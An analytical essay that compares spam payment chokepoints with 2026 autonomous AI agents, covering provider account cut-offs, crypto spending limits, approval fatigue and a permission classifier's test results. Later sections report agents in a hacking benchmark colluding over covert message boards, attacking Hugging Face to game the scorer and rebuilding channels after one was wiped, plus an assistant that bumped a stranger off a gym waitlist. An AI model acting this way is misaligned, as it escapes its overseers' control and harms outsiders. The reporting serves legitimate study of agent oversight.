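In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of the business that would be harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the websites behind them. They grouped the shops selling medicines, software and fake luxury goods into 45 affiliate programs, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission on sales.

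The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card, and 76 were authorised. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which showed which bank collected each payment for the shop. Only 13 banks appeared in the records, and three of them served the programs behind over 95% of the spam in the study.

| Service | Largest supplier's share | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
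| Domain registrar | Almost 40% of advertised domains | Under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web host | Over 10% of web servers | From $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Shop's bank | Over 60% of advertised domains | At least five days, often weeks, plus high fees |

Banks mattered so much partly because they were hard to replace. Registrars and hosts were also fairly concentrated, but a spammer who lost a web host could choose from thousands of others. Very few of the thousands of banks would knowingly take such customers, and each new account required checks by the bank and the card network.

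Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served these shops. A few undercover purchases could update the list of banks faster than the shops could open new accounts.

### When the accounts closed

The card networks and brand owners soon adopted a related approach. A brand owner bought a counterfeit product, the card network traced the payment to the shop's bank, and the bank had to act or risk a fine. Banks typically held back 10% of such a shop's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A shop that lost its account could lose that money too, in many cases over $1 million.

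McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs for two years and attempted 676 orders. Sales of counterfeit software collapsed after one large software manufacturer began, in November 2011, to complain about all the programs and pursue each new account they opened. One program told its spammers to stop sending customers because its bank had stopped working. A forum member wrote that the trade was ending, and a week later that every program had closed. Two survived, however, with their banks' help, by dropping that manufacturer's products and selling only counterfeits of other brands.

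Pharmacies coped better. The researchers looked at what happened to their next purchases after a shop stopped using a particular account.

| Next purchases | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The overall share of failures hardly differs, so complaints mostly forced programs to change banks. But after complaints, purchases failed for 6 of the 16 software accounts and only 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts. Though these numbers are small, they fit the rest of the evidence, and the campaign against pharmacies was less thorough.

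The steps that programs took to survive made business harder. Some pharmacies tried to keep out undercover buyers by demanding photo identification, and a spammer working for one of them complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other programs disguised their payments, in one case as payments to a Spanish car rental agency. Some tried PayPal or Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

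Google (2015) later counted disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, reports that similar pressure could limit services that take websites offline for a fee.

Payment was a better target than delivery because spammers could make up for a lower response rate by sending more messages, but extra messages were useless to a shop that couldn't collect its customers' money.

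### How far the comparison with agents holds

Spam supports the claim about persistence. Most people hated it, but purchases by a tiny fraction of recipients kept this automated trade going for years, despite filters, blacklists and the loss of major hosts. Those buyers wanted pills and didn't have to like spam or even think about it. An unscoped agent could likewise keep running on income from customers who have no interest in autonomous AI and don't know how the seller operates, if it could find such customers.

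The case provides much less evidence about autonomy. Nobody approved Storm's individual messages, but its worker bots could only fill in a template, send it and report back. They didn't choose what to sell, whom to approach or how to get past a filter. When McColo went offline, the bots were stuck until people found new servers. An agent able to find a new host by itself might recover faster, though spammers eventually managed it in two days without one. Like the criminals who now run attack agents, spammers made their money from cheap automation that followed instructions.

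Agents also cost far more per attempt than spam. Storm earned $7.86 per million messages, or less than a thousandth of a cent each. If an agent spent one cent on the model to write to each person and sold the same products, it would need one sale per 9,800 people to cover that cost, a response rate over 1,200 times Storm's. The retail attacker's agents cost about $25 per target scanned, roughly what Storm earned from three million messages.

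Individually written messages may well persuade more people than a template did. An agent could also plan a campaign and leave the sending to ordinary software, which would bring the cost per message back down. But then a handful of agents could run an enormous campaign, so a few buyers would support many messages but only a few agents.

Payment is the other large difference. The pharmacies needed banks because their customers paid by card. McCoy and colleagues cite a large online pharmacy that received more than 95% of its revenue from card payments. An agent paid in cryptocurrency can avoid banks except when someone converts between coins and ordinary money, such as when a customer buys coins or the operator cashes out.

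This helps an agent only if its customers will pay in cryptocurrency. The counterfeiters' failure with Bitcoin suggests that their customers wouldn't, but that was in 2012, when few people owned any. An agent selling to other agents or to crypto traders today would have less trouble, while one selling pills to the general public would probably still need to accept cards.

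## What cautious buyers and model providers still control

A few banks could hurt the spam trade because the shops that spam advertised had hardly anywhere else to collect card payments. AI agents similarly depend on the companies that train the best models, and those companies earn most of their money from customers who presumably want predictable products. Mainstream demand might therefore limit what risk-tolerant users can do with agents.

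### Who pays for the best models

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says that most of this revenue came from businesses that pay by use. Over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue from January to September.

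Anthropic took in another $17 billion or so in the third quarter, so those five customers paid roughly $8.3 billion in nine months. If the owners of all 135,000 OpenClaw installations SecurityScorecard reported had each paid Anthropic $200 a month, they would have paid $243 million over the same period, or less than 1% of its revenue.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing costs at $8.95 billion for the first half, or 55% of revenue. That covers running models for customers as well as training new ones, so it doesn't show how much customers contributed to training. But their payments came close to covering all of Anthropic's operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. (The much larger net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge caused by the company's rising valuation.)

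OpenAI's figures are less certain. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put its annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, at $50 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) takes its third-quarter revenue figure from an unnamed source, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) repeats a report, also from an unnamed source, of a $10.9 billion operating loss in the same quarter. If both quarterly figures are right, customers covered less than half of OpenAI's costs and investors covered the rest. Those investors presumably expect future customers to repay them, though. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) quotes the company's president as saying that businesses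 now provide most of its revenue.

Mainstream buyers pay for the best models, which risk-tolerant users then run too. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals trains its models to refuse crimes and to check before doing anything drastic, and people who run unscoped agents get models with the same training. During the two-week test of OpenClaw, the agent Ash kept asking for instructions even after its owner had told it to act on its own. The big developers can also slow progress for everyone. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and a delay at the leading companies may reach open-weight models a few months later.

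However, some users can get around the refusals. The Taiwanese attacker did so with altered open-weight models, though these worked less well. More importantly, developers train models to refuse harmful *requests*, and the owner of an unscoped agent may never make one. MJ Rathbun's operator asked it to fix bugs in scientific software and write a blog, which no sensible developer would train a model to refuse. The operator decided how long the agent ran, what it could access and whether anyone read its articles before it published them.

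Mainstream customers also pay for abilities that the niche needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) promotes models that can work for hours on large tasks, and says the robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. The same training benefits someone who wants an agent to run unsupervised for a month. In 2023, Auto-GPT's users had every permission setting they needed, but the model lost track of the task after a few minutes. Mainstream money has probably done more to make unscoped agents workable than to restrain them.

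### Closed accounts and higher bills

Providers have more direct power over people who use closed models. In 2026 two of them used it against OpenClaw's users.

Anthropic acted first. VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* (2026) says that the company introduced "client fingerprinting" early in the year, a technical check that effectively locked out outside tools like OpenClaw. According to the blogger DeepakNess (2026), Anthropic also banned some users but then reversed course.

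In February, Google suspended accounts on Antigravity, its programming platform, after their owners used them to run OpenClaw. Some owners were paying $250 a month. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted by VentureBeat, said "malicious usage" had degraded the service for everyone else. Several users complained that they had lost their whole Google accounts, but Google said it had cut off only their access to Antigravity. Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would drop support for Google, and some users said they would stop using Google's models. On 27 February, according to DeepakNess, Google said it was restoring the accounts.

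On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use its flat-rate Pro and Max plans with OpenClaw. They could still connect OpenClaw to Claude by paying for what it used, as The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) explains. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for this kind of use. An agent sends the model much of the same text at every step, and a provider can save money by storing text it has already processed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) says Anthropic's own tools make good use of this stored text, while tools like OpenClaw often didn't.

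The Next Web claims that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model time in a day. This can only describe extreme cases. At $3 per million tokens, the price it gives for text sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, $1,000 buys 333 million tokens. With requests of 48,282 tokens, the average that Borri and colleagues found for agents, the agent would have to send one every 12 or 13 seconds for 24 hours. VentureBeat more plausibly reports that subscribers paying $20 to $200 a month were using model time worth hundreds or even thousands of dollars more than they paid.

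In May, Anthropic offered a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on their plan, to spend at pay-as-you-go prices. Many developers were furious. Theo Browne, who runs a popular programming channel on YouTube, told people that their usage would fall by a factor of 25. Ben Hylak, who runs technology at an agent-monitoring startup, invited people to guess how many turns $20 would last. At the price and request size above, it would last about 138. OpenAI took the chance to court Anthropic's heaviest users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

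Anthropic then backed off again on the day the credits were due to start. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) announced that the company had paused the change and that outside apps could still draw on ordinary subscriptions. OpenClaw's users can't rely on this lasting, because Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page forbids other developers from routing requests through their users' plans.

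Google complained about overloaded servers and Anthropic about cost, but neither objected to autonomy itself. Subscribers lost access even if they approved every action their agent took, while anyone who paid by use could run an agent without limits. Commercial rivalry may also have played a part, since Steinberger had just joined OpenAI. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source.

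The cut-offs show that a provider can pick out one agent program and shut it off quickly, and it could do the same for safety reasons. Higher bills would also discourage owners from leaving an agent on all month when it achieves very little. But an OpenClaw owner can switch to a different model, whereas a spam shop that lost its bank often needed weeks to find another. There seems to be no count of how many people switched, paid the higher bills or quit, because most of the reporting is angry posts. OpenClaw kept growing, with millions of downloads in a single week that August.

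Price is also a badly aimed weapon. It hits hobbyists, who are mostly harmless, and misses criminals who run their agents on stolen accounts.

### Spending limits for crypto agents

Some companies that sell to crypto traders favor limits on AI agents, even though these traders have bought coins tied to agents they couldn't control. In BeInCrypto's *Crypto’s AI Agent Boom Comes With a Twist*, MinChi Park of the agent company CoinFello calls open-ended authority "a liability waiting for an incident". She recommends limiting an agent's permission to particular coins, a set amount and a set time, and letting the owner revoke it instantly.

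Park also says that demand for agents that protect investments already exceeds demand for agents that trade. Take someone who borrows $6,000 on the lending service Aave against $10,000 worth of cryptocurrency. Aave tracks a "health factor", which is the value of the collateral times a safety threshold, divided by the debt. With a threshold of 80%, it starts at

(10,000 × 0.8) / 6,000 ≈ 1.33

If the collateral loses more than a quarter of its value, the health factor falls below 1 and other users can liquidate the loan by repaying debt in exchange for some of the collateral. An agent that can only repay part of the loan from a reserve could prevent liquidation while the borrower is asleep. Such agents would have been useful in October 2025, when crypto markets liquidated over $19 billion of positions within hours and some exchanges' websites froze.

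This is a sensible use of a narrow agent, but Park gives no numbers to support her claim about demand, and CoinFello sells agents with these limits. The article's other expert, Ming Wu of 0G Labs, whose company sells infrastructure for AI agents, argues that agents also need chip-level isolation.

Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, launched an account for AI agents on 11 June 2026. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) describes its controls. The customer sets a spending limit and can confine the agent to a separate portfolio, from which it can't see their other holdings. The customer also decides how independently the agent acts, from giving a single recommendation to making one trade a day for a week or pursuing an investment idea indefinitely. At launch, Coinbase was still working on exact rules for the size of each trade and for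 what an agent could interact with.

Offering a product with limits doesn't show that its customers want tight ones. Coinbase also offers an agent that trades on its own with the customer's main balance, and it hasn't published how many people choose that option. It could answer much of this question by publishing what share of their balance customers typically let an agent spend.

Executives at a crypto conference in August also favoured limits. The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026) reports that Fahmi Syed of the Midnight Foundation was afraid of giving one agent access to all his accounts without set parameters, and that Bill Laboon of the Web3 Foundation wouldn't trust a language model with his retirement savings. They were describing what discourages ordinary people from using agents, and the panel mostly agreed that trust was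 one of the biggest obstacles to mainstream use. Their remarks are therefore better evidence for Grace's view of most buyers than for the preferences of the people who gave Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Even where the limits are real, they restrict only the agent's scope, which caps what the owner can lose but doesn't protect a stranger whom the agent defrauds.

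### How mainstream users gave up approvals

Many ordinary programmers were removing limits on their agents while crypto companies were advertising such limits. Anthropic studied this among Claude Code users in a February report, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. Claude Code then asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn the prompts off. Use of automatic approval roughly doubled, to over 40%, by the time users had completed 750 sessions. Anthropic thinks this happened because users gradually came to trust the agent.

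The heaviest users may also have been keener on automation from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

Experienced users also had a higher interruption rate, about 9% compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. The median stretch of unattended work was 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches grew much, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them.

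By the summer, users were giving agents much more autonomy. Anthropic's August figures show that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were so broad that the agent could run nearly anything.

Yet the same people paid attention to Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. This supports a modified version of Grace's argument, in which buyers insist on controlling the agent's goals but soon lose interest in controlling each step.

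Anthropic's answer was auto mode, the classifier that became Claude Code's default check in August. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. To compare the classifier with human review, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work with the agent. At some point in each session it replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands, and its totals imply this breakdown:

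| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers also became less attentive, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

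Anthropic benefits from this result, because customers who don't have to stop and click get more work out of an agent and presumably pay for more of it. The testers were working in a dummy environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the gap is so large that a realistic amount of extra care would hardly close it. Apollo Research, an outside safety company, found that the classifier still missed 7% of a set of deliberately difficult attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

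On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps. At large companies, administrators had to turn it on themselves at first and were to get notice before the default changed. The new default means less human oversight for users who used to read every prompt, but more control than before for those who had switched off all the checks. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

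Running agents without an approval step has become normal among Anthropic's paying customers. This doesn't seem to have started with the risk-tolerant minority. The likely cause is approval fatigue, and Hendrycks expects ordinary companies to drop their checks in much the same way. These customers' agents differ from Automaton mainly in that they usually work only on one company's code and have a job that ends.

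### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can exceed their scope even when everyone involved wants them to stay within it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, but auto mode blocked it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further beyond their scope, and their behaviour is the best reason to think that hobbyists and criminals are the wrong people to worry about.

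OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages.

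Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent assigned jobs to hundreds of others, and some deliberately risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

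Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. They didn't submit it because they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought the scorer would check how they had got it. The investigators understand that OpenAI had never switched on that check.

These agents had no approval step, but unlike Automaton, they were given a limited scope. OpenAI had set limits, which the agents got past, and their goal ended at a passing score. A mainstream company paid for everything, and most of the activity came from a model it had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

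The exact counts deserve some caution. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. These limits could change the numbers somewhat but not the overall account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies.

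Ordinary consumers can cause something similar on a tiny scale. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to remove a stranger from the list.

The most capable agents to break out of their limits in 2026 belonged to a leading developer, and nobody in the niche ran nearly as many agents at that level. The criminal who attacked online retailers, for example, was spending about $250 a day on models in August. A leading developer also has the strongest models months before anyone else, so its internal tests are the first place to look for anyone worried about what a very capable agent might do next year.

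But the comparison partly reflects who gets investigated. OpenAI disclosed the attack, let outsiders into its offices and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, and Scott Shambaugh had to piece together what happened from public posts. Agents that misbehave on private machines may never be noticed. The two dangers are also connected, because the niche later gets models of similar ability. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, expects attackers to start deploying groups of agents like these on purpose.

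OpenAI could at least respond, because it controlled the model and the machines. Axios reports that it deliberately slowed its research while it improved its safeguards. No one could do that for every copy of an open-weight model. But OpenAI's control didn't give it early warning. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. According to Axios, staff dealing with a server failure wiped the first board without knowing it existed, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days.
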